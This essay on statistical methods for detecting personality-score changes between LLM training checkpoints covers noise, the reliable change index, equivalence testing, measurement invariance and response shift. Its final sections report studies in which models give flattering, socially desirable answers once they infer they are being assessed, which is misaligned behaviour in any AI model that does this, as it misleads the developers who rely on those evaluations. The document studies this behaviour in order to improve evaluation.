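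The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly equal answers the model gives, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. If "3" has a probability of 40.1% and "4" has 40.0%, a shift in the last digits can change the answer from 3 to 4. That moves the score for a ten-statement trait by 0.1. The average computed from the probabilities would hardly move, which is a good reason to use it where the probabilities are available. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of noise is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so it mainly affects statements on which a model is undecided.

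Larger differences arise when several companies host the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists causes such as added safety filters and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and found that some hosts' answers differed from those of the researchers' own copy much more than others did.

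A developer can avoid most of this by running both checkpoints side by side on one machine, as Kaplan did for most comparisons. An outsider can't do this and has trouble telling whether the server or the model has changed. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) cited unannounced updates and answers that can't be reproduced as reasons to rethink regression testing for products built on other companies' models. Still, Lin's review cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's BFI scores stayed stable for about four months across two versions of the model.

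### Training again with another seed

Training also involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, can determine things like the order of the training examples, so two fine-tunes on the same data with different seeds end up with different weights.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of instructions, repeating each combination five times with different seeds. They gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. Every combination of model and data became substantially more harmful than the original regardless of seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another 0.82.

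Smaller effects may disappear when the training seed changes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three seeds, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averaging over the seeds gave a stable pattern. Results can also vary when the seed stays the same. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with the same seed varied as much in accuracy as six runs with different seeds, because the training software was not exactly repeatable.

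These studies measured harmfulness, bias and accuracy, so they do not show how far a trait score would move. Kaplan's retrained models agreed within their margins of error on behavioural tests. To measure the change in a trait score, a developer would have to retrain the model, at the same cost as the original training, and give it the questionnaire. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes this as too expensive for large models and proposes instead measuring how much scores vary across the last few checkpoints of a single run.

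Whether a seed difference counts as noise depends on what the developer wants to know. If an unlucky seed made the released checkpoint more ruthless, the change is real and users will encounter it. But a developer who attributes the change to the new training data needs to know that a second run on the same data would show it too.

### What more repetition buys

Suppose that a trait has K statements, and that a researcher puts each of them into W equivalent prompts and asks each prompt R times, for each of T training runs. If the sources of noise are independent, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard deviation) is approximately

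variance = w²/W + t²/T + a²/(K × W × R × T)

Here w is the standard deviation of the trait score between equivalent prompts, t is the standard deviation between training runs, and a is the standard deviation of a single repeated answer. Messing gives a fuller formula of this kind for language-model evaluations, but it omits the training term. R divides only a², so more repeats reduce only the noise from random answers.

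The table uses a = 0.6 and K = 10 from the earlier example, with invented values of 0.2 for w and 0.1 for t, and a single training run.

| Prompts | Repeats of each | Answers collected | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.11 |

Asking twenty prompts once each takes as many queries as asking one prompt twenty times, but removes far more noise. Adding more questions cannot reduce the noise below 0.10, because the remaining noise comes from the single training run.

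A researcher who uses one prompt and calculates the error only from the repeats would report 0.04 in the second row and 0.006 in the third, although the real uncertainty is nearly the same in both. In Messing's simulations, margins of error that ignore the choice of prompt and judge miss the true value more often as the number of test items grows, because they narrow around a value that is slightly off.

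Training can also change the noise floor, so one null test on the original model is not enough. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small or older models on personal essays, and the spread of the models' questionnaire answers fell by about 15–33%. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4o answered the BFI less consistently after fine-tuning. GPT-4o's score on the paper's robustness measure fell by 77% after training on insecure code and by 57% after training on secure code.

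### Freezing one prompt

The obvious remedy is to choose one prompt and use it word for word at every checkpoint. This lowers the visible noise, and any effect that the prompt has on both checkpoints equally cancels, as a constant offset does. What remains is the part of the prompt's effect that differs between the checkpoints. Suppose four equivalent prompts give these scores:

| Prompt | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
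|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| D | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.0 |

A developer who used only prompt A would report a fall of 0.2, while one who used only prompt D would report no change. Running prompt A a thousand times would only make the 0.2 figure look more certain.

Models react differently to the same change in a prompt. When *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed the answer options of a depression questionnaire, the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell significantly, while those of a Qwen model rose slightly. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions to an AI judge that graded four models' answers to factual questions, and the models' rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts.

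Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found the same problem in a probe that uses a model's internal activity to measure whether it registers that it is being tested. Differences between models accounted for little of the variance in the scores, and most of the rest came from how each model responded to each prompt. Noël concludes that adding prompts can fix this but adding test items cannot, and that comparing models requires more than one prompt.

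Neighbouring checkpoints are much more alike than a Llama and a Qwen model, so they should differ less in how they react to a prompt. But fine-tuning can still make them react differently. Rajput and colleagues compared three answer formats before and after training. In GPT-3.5, the spread of answers fell by 32% when the model answered with numbers and by 18% when it answered with words such as "agree". The measured change in spread depended on the format, though average scores may depend on it less.

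A developer can choose a fixed set of prompts, say twenty combinations of wording, order and answer format, give all of them to every checkpoint, and subtract one checkpoint's scores from another's prompt by prompt. Effects that both checkpoints share cancel. The spread of the twenty differences shows how much the result depends on the prompt, and is the basis for judging whether a change is larger than chance. It also helps to look at the differences one by one, because a real change that appears under only three of the prompts will nearly vanish in the average.

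## Deciding whether a change is larger than chance

Therapists face the same problem when a patient's depression score falls after treatment. They have to judge whether the patient has improved or the score would have fallen that far anyway. Clinical psychologists usually decide this with the reliable change index. The reasoning behind the index also applies to model checkpoints, although its formula doesn't.

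### The reliable change index

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divide the change in a person's score by the standard deviation that such changes would have if nobody had really changed:

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the scores before and after, and SD is the standard deviation of scores across a comparable group of people. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people, so SD × √(1 − reliability) is the typical error in one score. The √2 accounts for error in both scores. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because error alone would produce a change this large in only 5% of people.

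On a five-point agreeableness scale with an SD of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.80, the typical error in one score is 0.7 × √0.20, or 0.31, and the typical error in the difference between two scores is 0.44. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of 0.87 for reliable change. Someone whose score falls from 3.8 to 2.8 has therefore reliably changed, but a fall to 3.2 would be too small to count.

The first version of the index, published in 1984, left out the √2. Without it, the threshold in the example would be 0.61, and about 17% of unchanged people would count as changed. Christensen and Mendoza corrected the index in 1986, and the original authors accepted the correction immediately, according to the reference page *Reliable Change Index (RCI)*.

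Psychologists still disagree about which reliability to use, and Blampied (2022) regards the question as unresolved. In *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, Blampied recounts that Jacobson and Truax recommended test–retest reliability, but that many later researchers used Cronbach's alpha because it needs only one session. An alpha of 0.90 instead of 0.80 would lower the threshold from 0.87 to 0.61. Alpha measures how well answers to the different statements agree on one occasion, so it misses any error that shifts them all together between occasions. McAleavey (2021) argues that only test–retest reliability over short intervals should be used. Alpha is a particularly bad choice for language models, because response bias alone can make it high.

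People can also score better on a test because they have taken it before. Neuropsychologists often correct for this practice effect by subtracting the average gain of an untreated control group. A model that gets each statement in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier sessions, but training of any kind may shift its scores. The closest equivalent to a control group is a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on harmless data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used a version of GPT-4o trained on secure code as this control, and much of the fall in answer consistency appeared in that version too.

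### One model is one respondent

Evans (2025), in *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*, simulated 20,000 people whose true scores never changed, on a test with an SD of 1 and a reliability of 0.8. People counted as changed if their scores moved by more than 1.24, and in random samples this threshold correctly classified 95.12% of people as unchanged. Evans then removed the people with the lowest quarter and the highest tenth of first scores, as a clinic might if it turned away mild cases and referred severe ones elsewhere. This reduced the SD of first scores to about 0.52 and the calculated threshold to about 0.65. But the SD of the score changes, which came entirely from measurement error, only fell from 0.63 to about 0.60, so more than a quarter of these unchanged people would count as changed.

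Evans concludes that the standard deviation has to come from the data being analyzed. The simulation suggests that the reliability does too, because reliability falls when respondents become more alike, even if the test is just as precise.

Successive versions of one model count as a single respondent, so there are no differences between respondents from which to calculate reliability. Using an SD and a reliability from people would give a threshold of 0.87, but that threshold would reflect how much people's answers fluctuate. Using values from a collection of different models would bring in differences between developers and model sizes, which are unrelated to the error in one model's score.

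The formula still works if the researcher replaces the spread between people with the spread between repeated runs of the same model. All of that spread is error, so the reliability is zero and the denominator becomes

S_diff = SD_run × √2

Suppose a trait score has an SD of 0.3 between runs, close to the 0.29 in the earlier example for a single pass through a single prompt. Suppose also that each run uses its own wording and question order, so averaging over runs reduces the noise from both as well. The last row of the table adds an assumed SD of 0.1 between training seeds. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on any model.

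| What the developer compares | SD of one version's score | Threshold for a reliable change | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Averages of 20 runs | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Averages of 20 runs, with seed noise | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

A 0.2-point fall in agreeableness exceeds the threshold in the middle row, which applies to claims about this particular checkpoint, but not the threshold in the last row, which applies to claims about the training data. The last row assumes the two versions come from separate training runs. If the later version continues from the earlier one, seed noise enters the comparison only once and the threshold is 0.27.

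The minimum detectable change is larger than the threshold because noise can hide a real change. If the true change is exactly at the threshold of 0.19, the measured change will fall below it about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a true change must be at least 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times S_diff. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends doing this calculation before running a test, to see whether the test is worth running.

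The thresholds depend on the estimate of SD_run, which is imprecise when there are few runs. With five runs, the true SD could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with twenty runs, 0.8 to 1.5 times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows a more efficient method, in which the researcher measures the variance of the answers to each question and combines the results. In a simulated test of 100 questions and five runs, this estimate had about 500 times less variance than one from the five overall scores. The method works only if the errors on different questions are independent. If a prompt's wording pushes every answer the same way, the researcher has to estimate the SD from whole-run scores instead.

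Each version also needs its own SD, since training can change how much a model's answers vary. Maassen (2004), in *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, compared three ways to calculate the error and preferred one that allows for different variances before and after. For a model, this means replacing SD_run × √2 with √(SD₁² + SD₂²). People also differ in how much their scores vary. Salthouse, in *Implications of Within-Person Variability in Cognitive and Neuropsychological Functioning*, gave adults 16 cognitive tests in three sessions over about two weeks. Their scores fluctuated by as much as one would expect from 15 to 25 years of ageing, and some people's scores fluctuated far more than others'.

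Setting the temperature to zero makes any change look reliable, because the model gives nearly the same answers every time. The SD between repeats of one prompt drops to about zero, and so does the threshold. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer on a true/false test varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to zero rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

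### Pairing the answers

Subtracting the two checkpoints' scores prompt by prompt also lowers the threshold. Miller gives the standard error of the difference, meaning its typical error, as

SE_diff = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' scores across prompts. If r is 0.5, the threshold for averages of 20 runs falls from 0.19 to 0.13 at no extra cost. If fine-tuning has changed how the model reacts to each prompt, r will be lower and pairing will help less.

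Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the same 500 programming tasks throughout training. An unpaired comparison could not distinguish them. Pairing the results task by task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A developer could average questionnaire scores over neighbouring checkpoints in the same way, though this would make a sudden change at one of them harder to detect. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gains from pairing and averaging may differ on a trait questionnaire.

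### Is the unit the answer or the statement?

Suppose that ten statements measure agreeableness, and the researcher asks each of them twenty times at each checkpoint. Nine of the statements show no change, but the scored value for "Insult people" falls by two points every time, so the trait score falls by 0.2. If the researcher treats the 200 differences as independent, the standard error is 0.04, and the fall of nearly five standard errors looks much larger than chance. But repeated answers to one statement aren't independent evidence about agreeableness. If the researcher instead averages the differences for each statement and calculates the standard error from the ten averages, it is 0.2, and the fall is well within chance.

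The score on these ten statements fell, and repetition can establish that. The claim that agreeableness fell is broader, because ten other statements about agreeableness might have shown no change. Wang makes this distinction for tests of ability. If only a fixed set of questions matters, as with a driving test whose questions are public, the researcher needs to allow only for noise in the answers. If the questions represent something wider, the researcher must also allow for the choice of questions. In the example, the developer would probably learn more from the one statement whose score changed than from either calculation.

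Kaplan resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together because they are not independent. The method, known as the bootstrap, draws questions at random with replacement, recalculates the score difference many times and uses the spread of the results as the standard error. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent either. When Miller allowed for this grouping on a reading-comprehension test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, includes a correction for such grouping. Kaplan also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

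Short questionnaires do badly by this standard. Suppose training shifts the answers to some statements more than others, and these shifts have an SD of 0.5 points. Even after averaging away the noise in the answers, it would take about 49 statements per trait to detect a 0.2-point change 80% of the time. The IPIP-NEO has 60 per trait. The BFI has eight to ten, and with nine the minimum detectable change is about 0.47 points, or somewhat more after correcting for the small number of statements.

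### The old complaint about difference scores

Psychologists have long distrusted the practice of subtracting one score from another. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, argued that such scores "are rarely useful, no matter how they may be adjusted or refined". For two tests with equal variances, the reliability of the difference is

r_D = (r − c) / (1 − c)

where r is the reliability of each test and c is the correlation between the scores on the two occasions. With r = 0.85 and c = 0.75, r_D is (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.40. Two good tests thus produce a poor measure of change. People's true scores are similar on both occasions and largely cancel in the subtraction, while the errors remain.

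The objection applies to telling people apart by how much they changed. Rogosa and Willett answered it in 1983, and Willett's summary in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* calls the claim that difference scores are always unreliable a "standard myth". Williams and Zimmerman show why with an extreme case in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*. If everyone gains exactly the same amount and the test has a tiny error, the differences between people's measured gains are all error. The reliability of the gains is then zero, although the test measures each gain almost perfectly. Gu, Emons and Sijtsma (2018), in *Review of Issues About Classical Change Scores*, attribute the bad reputation of change scores to confusing change within a person with differences between people.

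A developer tracking one model does not need to rank it against others by how much it changed, so a difference-score reliability like 0.40 is no objection to the test. The test depends on the error in that model's own difference, which repeated runs can reduce. Even Cronbach and Furby held that the difference between a group's average scores is the best estimate of its average change.

Another of their warnings does apply to models. Raw gains depend on the error in the first score, so a respondent whose first score was too high by chance will tend to show a decline. Suppose a developer tests twenty equally agreeable checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score as the baseline. With an SD of 0.07, that score will be about 0.13 too high on average, and the next checkpoint will seem less agreeable. The developer should test the chosen checkpoint again and use only the new score as the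 baseline.

### When no change appears

A difference below the threshold may mean that nothing changed or that the test was too noisy to detect a change. *Evaluating Clinical Significance Through Equivalence Testing* (2017) addresses this problem in therapy, where researchers want to show that treated clients have become indistinguishable from healthy people. Ordinary significance tests cannot show this.

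In equivalence testing, the researcher assumes that the two versions differ meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest change that would be harmless, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The versions count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. A 90% interval leaves a 5% risk of error at each end.

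Suppose that agreeableness rises by 0.05 between checkpoints. With a single run of each version, the interval for the change is −0.65 to 0.75, so the score could look stable even if the true change were three quarters of a point. With averages of 20 runs, the interval is −0.11 to 0.21, and the developer can claim equivalence within 0.25 but not within 0.20. About 39 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.20 if the true change were zero.

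If the developer wants to claim that the training data do not affect agreeableness, the interval also has to include seed noise, which widens it to between −0.23 and 0.33. More repeats would hardly narrow it. Even if the measured change were zero, an SD of 0.1 between seeds would be consistent with a change of 0.23.

Kaplan fixes the equivalence bounds in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose interval ends at 0.21 can set the bound at 0.25 after seeing the result.

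### A hundred comparisons in one training run

A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable for a single comparison, but a developer who checks five traits at each of twenty checkpoints makes 100 comparisons and should expect about five false alarms even if nothing changes. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. At 0.05% per comparison, the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 3.48, and the threshold for averages of 20 runs rises from 0.19 to 0.33. The minimum detectable change also rises, from 0.27 to 0.41, so the developer gets fewer false alarms but misses more real changes.

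*evalci* offers two less blunt corrections and applies them to every comparison made, so that nobody can correct only for the ones they report. Both start by sorting the p-values, the probabilities of seeing differences at least this large by chance, from smallest to largest. With 100 comparisons, Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, flagging changes until one fails. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that is at most 0.05 × its rank/100 and flags everything up to it. It aims to keep the share of false alarms among the flags below 5%. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0019 and the others are all above 0.03, Holm's method flags two changes and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four.

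Both methods need the full list of p-values, which a developer doesn't have in the middle of a training run. A more practical option is to repeat the test on both versions, with new prompts and new runs, whenever a score crosses the ordinary threshold. Only about 5% of false alarms would recur, so five per training run would fall to one every four training runs. A change that the test detects 80% of the time would be detected in both rounds 64% of the time.

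### Slow drift

Stricter thresholds make slow drift harder to catch. In the earlier example of a score that falls by 0.05 at every checkpoint, each comparison with the previous checkpoint has only about an 8% chance of flagging a change at a threshold of 0.19. Comparing with a fixed early checkpoint would typically reveal the drift by the fourth checkpoint.

The fixed reference is worth running more times than the later checkpoints, because any error in its score affects every later comparison. If its score were 0.15 too high, later checkpoints would seem to have declined. Using 400 runs of the reference and 20 of each later checkpoint also lowers the threshold from 0.19 to about 0.13.

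Factories have long used a cumulative-sum chart to catch small, lasting shifts in a production process. At each step, the inspector takes the shortfall from the reference, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (reference − score_t) − allowance)

The allowance is often half the SD of a score, and a total above about five SDs signals a change. With an SD of 0.07, the allowance is 0.035 and the limit is 0.35. The table shows, without random error, a score that drops by 0.10 at the first checkpoint and stays at that lower level.

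| Checkpoint | Fall since previous (limit 0.19) | Fall since reference (limit 0.13) | Cumulative sum (limit 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.260 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.390 |

Neither comparison reaches its limit, but the cumulative sum does at the sixth checkpoint. Random errors tend to cancel in the sum, while a lasting shift accumulates. A second chart with the sign reversed detects rises. An error in the reference would accumulate in the same way as a real shift, which is another reason to measure the reference well.

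### A reliable change may not matter

With enough runs, a developer can distinguish any change, however small, from chance. Training changes the weights, so the average answer nearly always shifts slightly, and ten thousand runs will be enough to detect the shift. But even a reliably detected change of 0.01 on a five-point scale is unlikely to affect anyone.

Jacobson and Truax give the example of a treatment for obesity. If everyone in the treated group loses about two pounds and an untreated group loses none, the effect can be statistically large but trivial for the patients. To count a patient as recovered, they therefore require both a reliable change and a score that has moved into the normal range. In their worked example, the patients average 40 points, healthy people average 60, and both groups have an SD of 7.5. One patient rises from 32.5 to 47.5. With a reliability of 0.80, the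 index is 15 / 4.74, or 3.16, so the change is reliable. But 47.5 is still below 50, the midpoint between the groups, so by that criterion the patient has improved but not recovered.

No healthy population of models exists to supply such a midpoint, but a developer could build a substitute from versions whose behaviour is already known. If sound versions of a model average 4.0 on agreeableness and versions deliberately made harmful average 3.2, a score below 3.6 would be closer to the harmful group. Kaplan's earlier work on running models more efficiently used positive controls of this kind, where an effect was known to exist. The method fails if harmful versions rate themselves as agreeable as sound ones, because no cutoff will then separate the two groups.

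## Whether the questionnaire measures the same thing after training

A cutoff that separates sound versions of a model from harmful ones works only if a score of 3.6 corresponds to the same behaviour at every checkpoint. This means the offset and slope in the score equation have to stay the same throughout training. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they usually check it when they translate a questionnaire or give it to a new group of people.

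### Same structure, same slopes, same offsets

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, call a questionnaire measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

A questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups if respondents with the same trait level are equally likely to give any particular set of answers, whichever group they come from. In a regression test, the two groups are the earlier and later checkpoints.

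Real questionnaires rarely meet such a strict condition, so psychologists also use weaker levels. They give each statement j its own offset and slope, x_j = a_j + b_jθ + e_j, and ask how much stays the same:

1. Same structure: the same statements depend on the same trait in both groups.
2. Same slopes: a one-point rise in the trait moves the answer to each statement equally far in both groups.
3. Same offsets: respondents with equal trait levels give the same average answer to each statement.

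If the structure and slopes are the same, a researcher can ask whether agreeableness is more closely linked to income in one country than in another. To say that one country is more agreeable on average, the researcher also needs equal offsets. If a translator renders "Insult people" with a verb closer to "tease", equally agreeable people will agree with it more often, and their country will look less agreeable. A regression test also compares averages, so it needs the same structure, slopes and offsets.

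The usual check requires a few hundred people from each group. The researcher fits one set of slopes and offsets to both groups and measures how much worse it fits than separate sets. But a checkpoint is a single respondent. Sühr and colleagues found that without assigned characters, a model's answers varied too little for this analysis, even at higher temperatures. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models but left out factor analysis because it is unclear how to construct a sample of models. A developer can create variation by assigning characters, but this has the same drawback as Serapio-García and colleagues' simulated respondents.

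Sühr and colleagues tested whether a personality questionnaire measures the same thing in language models as in people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 completed the 60-statement BFI-2, an updated Big Five Inventory, 100 times in each of three settings. People's answers fall into five clusters, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced these clusters in any setting, so the questionnaire does not have the same structure in these models as in people.

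The researchers also compared the models with about a million people on a 50-statement questionnaire. They measured "agree bias", the average score on forward-keyed statements minus the average score on reverse-keyed ones, which is twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' formula. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, higher than for 89% of people, and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

A regression test compares two versions of a model with each other, not with people. The versions might answer alike even if neither answers like a person, and these experiments don't test whether they do. But GPT-4 was OpenAI's successor to GPT-3.5, and its bias was 0.45 points lower (half the difference between 1.5 and 0.6). That is enough to lower the score on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items by the same amount.

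### Response shift

Organisational researchers ran into a similar problem in the 1970s when they evaluated courses for managers. A manager might rate their own listening 4 out of 5, take a course that teaches what good listening involves, improve, and then give themselves a 3 because their standard is now higher.

These researchers called a change in the trait itself alpha change. Beta change is a change in how the respondent uses the scale, which alters the offset or the slope. Gamma change is a change in what the respondent takes the question to be about, which alters the structure. Health researchers use the term response shift for changes that are not in the trait itself.

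| Kind | Example in a person | Example in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | An operation relieves a patient's back pain, and the rating falls from 7 to 3 | Training on patient replies to complaints makes a model kinder to users, and its agreeableness score rises |
| Beta | After a kidney stone, a patient rates the same backache 4 instead of 7 | Training as a grader teaches a model to save 5 for extreme cases, and it rates itself 4 where it used to choose 5 |
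| Gamma | A patient with a chronic illness starts to judge quality of life by time with family instead of fitness | A model learns to tell users that it has no feelings, and rejects "Sympathize with others' feelings" for that reason |

In the gamma example, the model treats users as it did before, but its agreeableness score falls. The model's answer now depends on what developers want models to say about AI.

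Researchers sometimes ask people after the course to rate how they were before it. If the manager now rates their earlier self 2 and their current self 3, both ratings use the same standard. A later checkpoint has no memory of the earlier one, but a developer could show it unlabelled conversations from both versions and have it rate the assistant in each. This costs most of what an AI judge would, and the ratings are no longer self-reports.

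### Answers that move while behaviour stays put

The table starts with a model that averages 4.0 on forward-keyed statements and 2.0 on reverse-keyed ones. Each later row changes only the model's answering habits. The trait score and the bias come from Meyer and colleagues' formulas.

| Change in answering | Forward | Reverse | Trait score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
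| Answers 0.3 higher on every statement | 4.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | +0.3 |
| Answers 0.3 closer to the flattering end | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Gives a neutral 3 to half of the statements | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Moves answers half as far again from the middle | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Balanced keying corrects only for the extra agreement. Each of the other three habits changes the agreeableness score by 0.3 to 0.5 points, while the bias figure stays at zero.

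Safety training could plausibly produce the neutral answers, since a model that avoids describing its feelings may choose the middle option. Scoring refusals as 3 would produce the same half-point fall. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* treats missing answers as a separate signal, and a developer can report the share of refusals and neutral answers next to each score. The share of 1s and 5s is also worth reporting, because it doubled in GPT-4o after training on insecure code.

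Scores near the top of the scale can completely hide a change. Suppose the scale stops at 5, but a model's tendency to endorse "Have a soft heart" would put it at 5.6 if the scale went that high. The model answers 5, and it still answers 5 if training lowers the tendency to 5.1. Repeating the question doesn't help, because every run returns 5.

Training text can contain the questionnaire itself. Meyer and colleagues found more response bias on questionnaires and tasks about risk (0.51 on average) than on personality questionnaires (0.30), which they suspect is because training data include more about personality tests. If so, adding text about a questionnaire to the training data between two versions of a model could change how the model answers it. To guard against memorised wording, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 rephrase every statement, then corrected the results by hand. A developer could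 keep a rephrased questionnaire private and track the gap between the model's scores on it and on the published one. If the gap widens from one checkpoint to the next, the model has probably learned something about the published wording.

Developers also publish descriptions of the character they want a model to have, as Meyer and colleagues note. A model whose training data describe it as warm and honest may learn to rate itself that way. The same training may also make it warmer towards users, and a questionnaire cannot distinguish that change from a change in how the model describes itself.

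### Steadier answers after fine-tuning

Rajput and colleagues found that the spread of answers fell after fine-tuning, which seems helpful for a regression test. They trained five models on personal essays by writers with known Big Five profiles. Each trait was marked as high or low, giving 32 possible profiles. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce the essays, and two forms of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), in which a model learns from pairs of essays, one fitting and one less fitting.

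They attribute the steadier answers to both kinds of training, but their table of variances covers only SFT. They also calculate the variance over answers for the 32 requested profiles, so it may have fallen partly because the models distinguished the profiles less well after training. That would mean a smaller slope and not just less noise.

The accuracy results give some support to this reading. Rajput and colleagues requested each of the 32 profiles and counted how often the questionnaire returned all five traits correctly. Adding up their results for the four open models gives 128 attempts per method, where guessing would succeed four times:

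| Training | Profiles matched out of 128 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| SFT | 6 |
| ORPO | 5 |
| DPO | 3 |

These differences are too small to rank the methods, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. When they repeated the experiment with about half of the questionnaire, including example answers, added to the training data, the matches stayed close to chance. So the scores became steadier but didn't reflect the requested personality any better. A developer who recalculated the noise floor after such training would count smaller changes as reliable, even though the questionnaire had become no more accurate.

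### Flattering answers

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave language models a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 statements, starting a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 got one statement at a time, its scores were fairly close to the middle of the scale. With 20 at a time, its agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift over the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

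The statements were the same in both cases, so the shift came from how GPT-4 answered them. Rephrasing the statements, shuffling them or changing the temperature made little difference. Reverse-keying every statement halved the shift but did not change its direction. If a tendency to agree had caused the shift, its direction would have reversed.

The size of the shift also differed between versions of the same product line. The table compares one statement per prompt with ten.

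| Model | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 |

If a developer had given Llama 2 and Llama 3 ten statements at a time, this effect alone would have made the model's character appear to improve by about half a point, though the two are separate releases, not neighbouring checkpoints.

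These models are old, and newer results are mixed. Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave each statement its own conversation and found that models clustered near the middle of every trait scale, much as GPT-4 did with single statements. This suggests that asking one statement at a time still removes much of the flattery, although most of the 56 they tested were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes that alignment training, which makes assistants helpful and safe, appears to produce socially desirable answers, but it did not check the profiles against the models' behaviour. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment in which models avoided claiming less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly but showed them when prompted indirectly.

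### Recognising the test

Salecha and colleagues think models give flattering answers because they infer that someone is assessing them. Given five random statements from a personality questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized the source more than 90% of the time. Even when GPT-4 saw only one statement at a time, telling it that it was taking a Big Five questionnaire shifted its answers about as much as showing it five at once.

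Recognition doesn't fully explain the shifts, however. GPT-3.5 recognised the questionnaire only 45% of the time but shifted by 0.34 points, which is between the shifts of the two Claude 3 models.

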